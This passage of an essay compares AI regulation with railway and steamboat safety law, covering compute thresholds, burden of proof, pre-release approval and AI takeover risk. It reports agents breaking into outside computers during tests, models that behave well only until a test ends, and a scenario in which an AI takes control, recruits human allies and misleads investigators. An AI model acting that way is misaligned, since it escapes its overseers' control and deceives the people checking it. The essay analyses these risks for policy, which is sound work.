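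The developer could instead base the argument on a safeguard that can't detect when it is being tested. For example, separate network equipment could block every address except those on a short approved list. Testers can attack that equipment directly, and it will apply the same rules to their traffic as to any other. The claim would then depend on whether the equipment has a flaw and whether the model could get out through an approved address. Security engineers have long experience with such questions, though that experience is less reassuring if the model is good at finding new flaws.

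### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers must also decide which systems a standard covers. They can't measure danger directly, so they often use something easier to measure, such as size. According to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*, the 1852 law exempted ferries, tugs and all steamers under 150 tons, although small boats had boilers too.

AI laws mostly set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, and the California and New York thresholds are 10²⁶. Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and nobody has to understand how the model works to measure it.

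But a fixed threshold covers more and more models as developers spend more on training. GPT-4 was probably the first to pass 10²⁵, in 2023, and by the middle of 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above it. Many of these were no longer near the frontier.

The opposite problem, that a threshold can miss a capable model, is more serious for safety. Epoch AI researchers and their co-authors estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years, well below the American thresholds. Eight months later it would take 6.25 × 10²⁴, below the European one too. The rate may be different now, and the estimate leaves out what a model gains after training from better tools or more time to reason.

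A threshold based on cost can become outdated even faster. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the training also cost more than $100 million. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of that much compute would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. By then $100 million would buy more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the bill's effective compute threshold would have tripled without legislators voting to change it.

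An earlier draft of SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. That clause would have stayed useful for longer, but it required someone to measure performance, and legislators removed it. The remaining option is to keep revising the compute threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate models that fall below it, and a California agency must recommend updates every year from 2027. Compute is good enough for deciding which models to examine first, but using less of it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

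### Who has to prove what

When nobody can explain a failure, whether a service can run may depend on who has the burden of proof. Under the Act of 1842, a line could open unless an officer reported a danger and gave his grounds. From 1994, a train operator could not start until somebody had accepted its safety case. If the evidence is missing, the first rule lets the service go ahead and the second prevents it.

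Congress shifted the burden in a different way in 1838. If a steamboat's boiler burst and injured someone, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence until the owner showed otherwise. An injured passenger could hardly have proved why a boiler burst when engineers disagreed about the causes of explosions. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the clause in one case in the 1850s and found that the owners had not disproved negligence. The clause was a fair way to decide who should pay, but it did less to prevent explosions, if Langlois and colleagues are right that the Act had no measurable effect on them.

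*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. One of them recommends "affirmative safety", a principle of nuclear regulation that requires developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance.

Requiring the developer to prove safety is practical because the developer has the model, the logs and most of the experts. It also gives the developer a reason to pay for research into failures it can't explain. If the regulator has to prove danger instead, the developer may be better off not knowing their cause.

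However, nobody can yet show that a very capable general-purpose model will almost never cause a catastrophe, so a strict version of the rule could amount to a ban. Large companies would also comply more easily than small ones. Regulators might become too cautious, since the public would blame them for an accident but would seldom notice if they delayed a useful product.

The burden of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. It is reasonable to make the regulator prove that a writing assistant with no access to outside systems is dangerous. A developer that wants to publish the weights of a model capable of helping with a major attack should have to prove that publishing them is safe, because it can't take them back.

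Many systems fall between these two, and the railway Acts of 1842 and 1873 suggest a way to handle them. The regulator would need only reasonable grounds, such as one unexplained break-in, to suspend a particular use for a month at a time. Before starting again, the developer would have to show what it had changed, but would not have to explain the break-in completely. It might be enough to show that the agent no longer had the access it had misused, and that the new restriction held when outsiders attacked it.

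## Whether society can afford to learn from AI accidents

Britain made its railways safer by letting companies run them, investigating accidents and, often much later, making rules. People died in these accidents, but the country could survive them and learn from them. After the Armagh rail disaster killed 80 people, inspectors, newspapers and Parliament could still investigate the cause. A sufficiently bad AI accident might leave nobody able to investigate.

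### Why people learned from train wrecks

Adams thought railway disasters were unusual among causes of death because some good came of them. After each one, he wrote, "the whole world travels with an appreciable increase of safety". The public and the courts held the company responsible, ingenious people looked for the cause, and somebody invented a remedy. He thought people learned far less from deaths caused by drink, bad sewers and poor ventilation, which were far more common, because everyone had got used to them.

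He overestimated how quickly railway accidents led to reform. Block working became compulsory twenty-eight years after the Clayton Tunnel collision, and railway workers mostly died one at a time, more like the people he described dying from bad sewers. But he had noticed that a train wreck was visible to everyone, harmed only people on or near the train, and left society able to investigate it.

Society could also recover and learn from most of the AI incidents of 2026. Nobody died when agents broke into outside computers, and the companies could fix the faulty test environments afterwards. But these incidents were harder to notice than a train wreck, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own.

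Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of its foundation, fears a very different kind of failure, an AI takeover. In a lecture that Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*, he defined this as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and a person who tried to stop them would do no better than one trying to stop the US military. The public might not recognise a takeover. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano expects such a system could recruit human allies and leave people unsure whether to blame AI, the government or technology companies. It could also mislead investigators, a problem Major-General Hutchinson did not face with the runaway carriages at Armagh.

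Publishing a model's weights could be an irrecoverable failure, even without an AI takeover, if the model turned out to be good at designing diseases.

### Forty-nine years and one year

Parliament first legislated on railway safety in 1840 and provided for compulsory block working 49 years later. People died because of the delay, but the rule was not obsolete when it came, because trains in 1889 still ran into the train ahead in much the same way as in 1840. The response to the Armagh accident was quicker, but still slow by the standards of AI. The Great Northern of Ireland had until May 1892, nearly three years after the accident, to install its equipment.

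The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single capabilities index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The highest score was 153 in November 2025. It has since reached 174, according to Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data. The last two scores come from different versions of the index, so the comparison is approximate, but the best models seem to have improved about as much in one year as they did between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

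Epoch's longer trend is slower, at 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the record would still rise by about 41 points in the time that passed between the Armagh accident and the Great Northern's deadline. A rule based on an accident with one model could easily take effect after almost everyone has stopped using it.

The index measures test performance, which can overstate how useful a model is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

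Some forecasters nevertheless expect progress to speed up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

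METR's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The speed-up also surprised the forecasters, whose most aggressive model put its probability below 4 per cent. A model that was so wrong about the present could be wrong about 2027 in either direction. But even if the forecast is five years too early, lawmakers have perhaps six years to do what took Parliament 49.

### Inspectors and miles of line

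The state had very few railway inspectors during the boom of the 1840s. Major-General Pasley did most of the inspecting in 1846, when companies opened roughly 600 miles of line. In 1848 they opened nearly 1,200 miles, and the Railway Commissioners had about three inspecting officers. Each officer had about 400 miles of new railway to examine that year, as well as accidents to investigate.

AI regulators have more staff than that. In 2025 the European AI Office employed more than 125 people, though many of them worked on other parts of the AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year. The American institute had much less, with up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. Epoch lists 41 models released in the first half of 2026, and thirteen of them scored higher than the best model of the previous November. A hundred specialists should be able to examine thirteen models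 in six months.

Comparing AI regulators with early railway inspectors makes the regulators look better equipped than they are, because an officer could see most of what mattered on a new branch line in a day, while nobody knows how long it would take to examine a frontier model properly. AI regulators mainly lack knowledge and guaranteed access. More inspectors would probably not have prevented the Dee Bridge collapse, because engineers then knew too little about cast iron.

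### The chance of coming through *k* failures

Suppose that each serious AI failure has a probability *p* of being irrecoverable, and that the failures are independent of one another. The chance of coming through *k* of them is then

(1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1 per cent, society has about a 61 per cent chance of coming through fifty failures.

| Value of *p* | 10 failures | 50 failures | 200 failures |
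|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 61 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 60 per cent | 8 per cent | Less than 0.01 per cent |

Inspectors investigated 1,234 railway accidents between 1870 and 1876, far more than fifty. For a society to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving that many, *p* would have to be below about one in 12,000. Parliament never had to consider *p* because it was effectively zero for train accidents.

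The value of *p* could also change as people learn and models improve. If the lessons of each failure make the next one 5 per cent less likely to be irrecoverable, the chance of getting through fifty failures without an irrecoverable one rises from 61 to 83 per cent. If models gain power faster than people learn to control them, so that *p* grows by 5 per cent with each failure, the chance falls to about 12 per cent.

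Nobody knows *p*, and experience is a poor way to estimate it. If society survived fifty serious failures, we could conclude by the 3/*n* rule, with 95 per cent confidence, only that *p* was below about 6 per cent, which doesn't rule out any row of the table.

The American nuclear regulator can learn from serious faults without waiting for disasters. When a power station reports one, the regulator estimates how likely it was to have damaged the reactor core, given which safety systems were still working. It can do this because engineers know how those systems depend on each other. An AI regulator couldn't calculate a reliable figure, but after each incident it could at least ask what else would have had to go wrong for it to become a disaster.

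Most published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe cover a period of time, so they aren't values of *p*, but they indicate how much opinions differ. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton putting the risk at 10 per cent within twenty years on one occasion and at more than 50 per cent on another. Christiano thinks the risk of a takeover in the next year is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. If that year brought ten serious failures, a total risk of 10 per cent would mean a *p* of about 1 per cent.

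### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think such probability estimates should guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they point out that a car insurer has records of similar accidents and a poker player has an exact model of the game, while AI forecasters have neither. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because its true probability may be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until astronomers took more measurements.

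Their best argument is that organisations try a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will switch it off and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory. On this view, society sees many minor failures before it risks a serious one, much as it did with railways. It should also have plenty of time to learn from them if AI's transformative effects unfold "over decades", as Narayanan expects in slides for *AI as Normal Technology*.

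Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to limit and repair damage whatever its cause. Companies can filter fraudulent emails, suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and hospitals can fix flaws in their software. These measures would help against both criminals and a misaligned AI.

History gives some support to the view that society can learn from AI accidents. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws better than unaided people can. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these programs helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had fuller access to their own systems. They admit that the early years of internet attacks were rough, with fifteen-year-olds bringing down major websites.

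The break-ins of 2026 are a problem for the argument about adoption because the agents attacked outside computers during tests, before any customer had trusted them with anything. A model that recognises a test can also behave well until the test is over. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better AI will help to detect. They may be right, but recent models have become harder to monitor.

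They say where their optimism could fail. They leave out military AI, and they accept that one company could become so large that an accident there would harm everyone. They also concede that resilience needs many agencies to coordinate and that the US federal government is bad at this.

### The case for approval before release

Supporters of approval argue that wrongly releasing a model can do far more harm than wrongly delaying one. If an official holds back a harmless model for three months, users lose about 3.5 points on Epoch's index at its long-run trend, roughly the difference between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. If the official approves a model that helps someone start an epidemic, nobody can undo the harm. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Narayanan and Kapoor were responding in 2026, agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI is abnormal because its dangers can surprise even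 its developers.

Drug regulation provides the strongest precedent. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the evidence for its safety was poor. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children. Kelsey didn't know about this danger when she first refused, so a rule that puts the burden of proof on the company can prevent a harm that nobody has yet identified. But Congress only began requiring evidence of safety before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine killed about a hundred people.

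*An FDA for AI?* (2024) considers whether FDA-style approval would work for frontier models. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, wrote it with Carson Ezell. Approval works best when a regulator can define the product, run experiments that reveal its harms and hold an identifiable company responsible. Carpenter and Ezell found that frontier models fit these conditions poorly because the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread beyond the original user, and many parties share the work of building and running a system. They didn't rule approval out, but they thought governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

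Ansari shows why defining the product is difficult. An ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once may take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. A customer could therefore add abilities after release by paying for more computing, and would then be using a more capable system than the one an official approved.

Critics of approval also fear that officials would turn today's mistaken ideas into rules. *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016) disputes an argument for government planning by the historian Mark Casson. Casson designed a network of 13,000 miles that could have done the work of the 20,000 miles Britain had in 1914, and argued that stronger planning from 1845 would have avoided most of the waste. Odlyzko thinks planning would probably have made things worse. Nearly everyone in the 1840s,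 including the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, believed that railways should join large cities by the straightest possible route. Local traffic turned out to matter much more than they expected, so government planners would have built even more of the wrong lines.

An AI regulator could make a similar error by requiring the wrong tests. Still, the example counts more against planning an industry than against checking its safety. Captain Tyler could ask for a buffer at Ballynahinch without deciding where the line should go.

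The fear of lost benefits has better support. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government tried in the 1990s to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also expect licensing to leave the market to a few large companies, so a flaw in one model would affect more people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that approval would gain very little time, since models with published weights are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. But a few months could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used the time to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for voluntary testing before release, so they disagree with supporters of approval partly about who should have the power to refuse.

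### If a takeover could come within a year

In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He expects the dangerous period to begin inside AI companies, as AI systems help build their successors. If he is right, approval before release would come too late, and there might be no long series of small accidents to learn from.

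An OpenAI board member wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now and fix their security first, which could take six to twelve months. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company with weak security later paused because its model seemed dangerous, a rival country could steal its methods and continue the development itself.

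The history of nuclear weapons gives this argument some support. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got past the American bomb project's security. Ord concluded that even if the leading AI developer had security that strict, rivals would stay close behind, leaving it little time for last-minute safety work.

Christiano was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board, and admits that few people share his view. He changed his mind partly because of METR's estimate and partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. This is good evidence that AI is becoming more capable very quickly, but much weaker evidence that an AI system would try to take control or that it would succeed.

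### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest tracking how quickly AI is adopted. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption for work where mistakes have serious consequences, even where no regulation prevented it. The other positions can also be tested, though their supporters might not accept the tests.

| Position | Evidence that should strengthen it | Evidence that should weaken it |
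|---|---|---|
| Resilience is enough | Ordinary defences stop most attacks by AI agents | Businesses hand over critical work within months, or one incident defeats several defences at once |
| Governments should approve models before release | Official testers find serious dangers that developers missed | Approved models fail in ways the tests did not cover |
| Approval costs too much | Approved models arrive late and cause just as many incidents | Incidents fall and small developers stay in the market |
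| A takeover could come soon | AI keeps speeding up AI research, and models resist control in ordinary use | Progress slows, or methods of control work on models that cannot recognise a test |

Another year without an AI takeover would be weak evidence about the risk, because someone who puts it at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at zero would both consider that the likely outcome. Forecasts about AI's ability to do research are easier to check. If AI still can't replace the best human researchers at the end of 2028, the case for an immediate emergency will be much weaker. If it can do so in 2027, it will be much harder to argue that society has decades to learn from small accidents.
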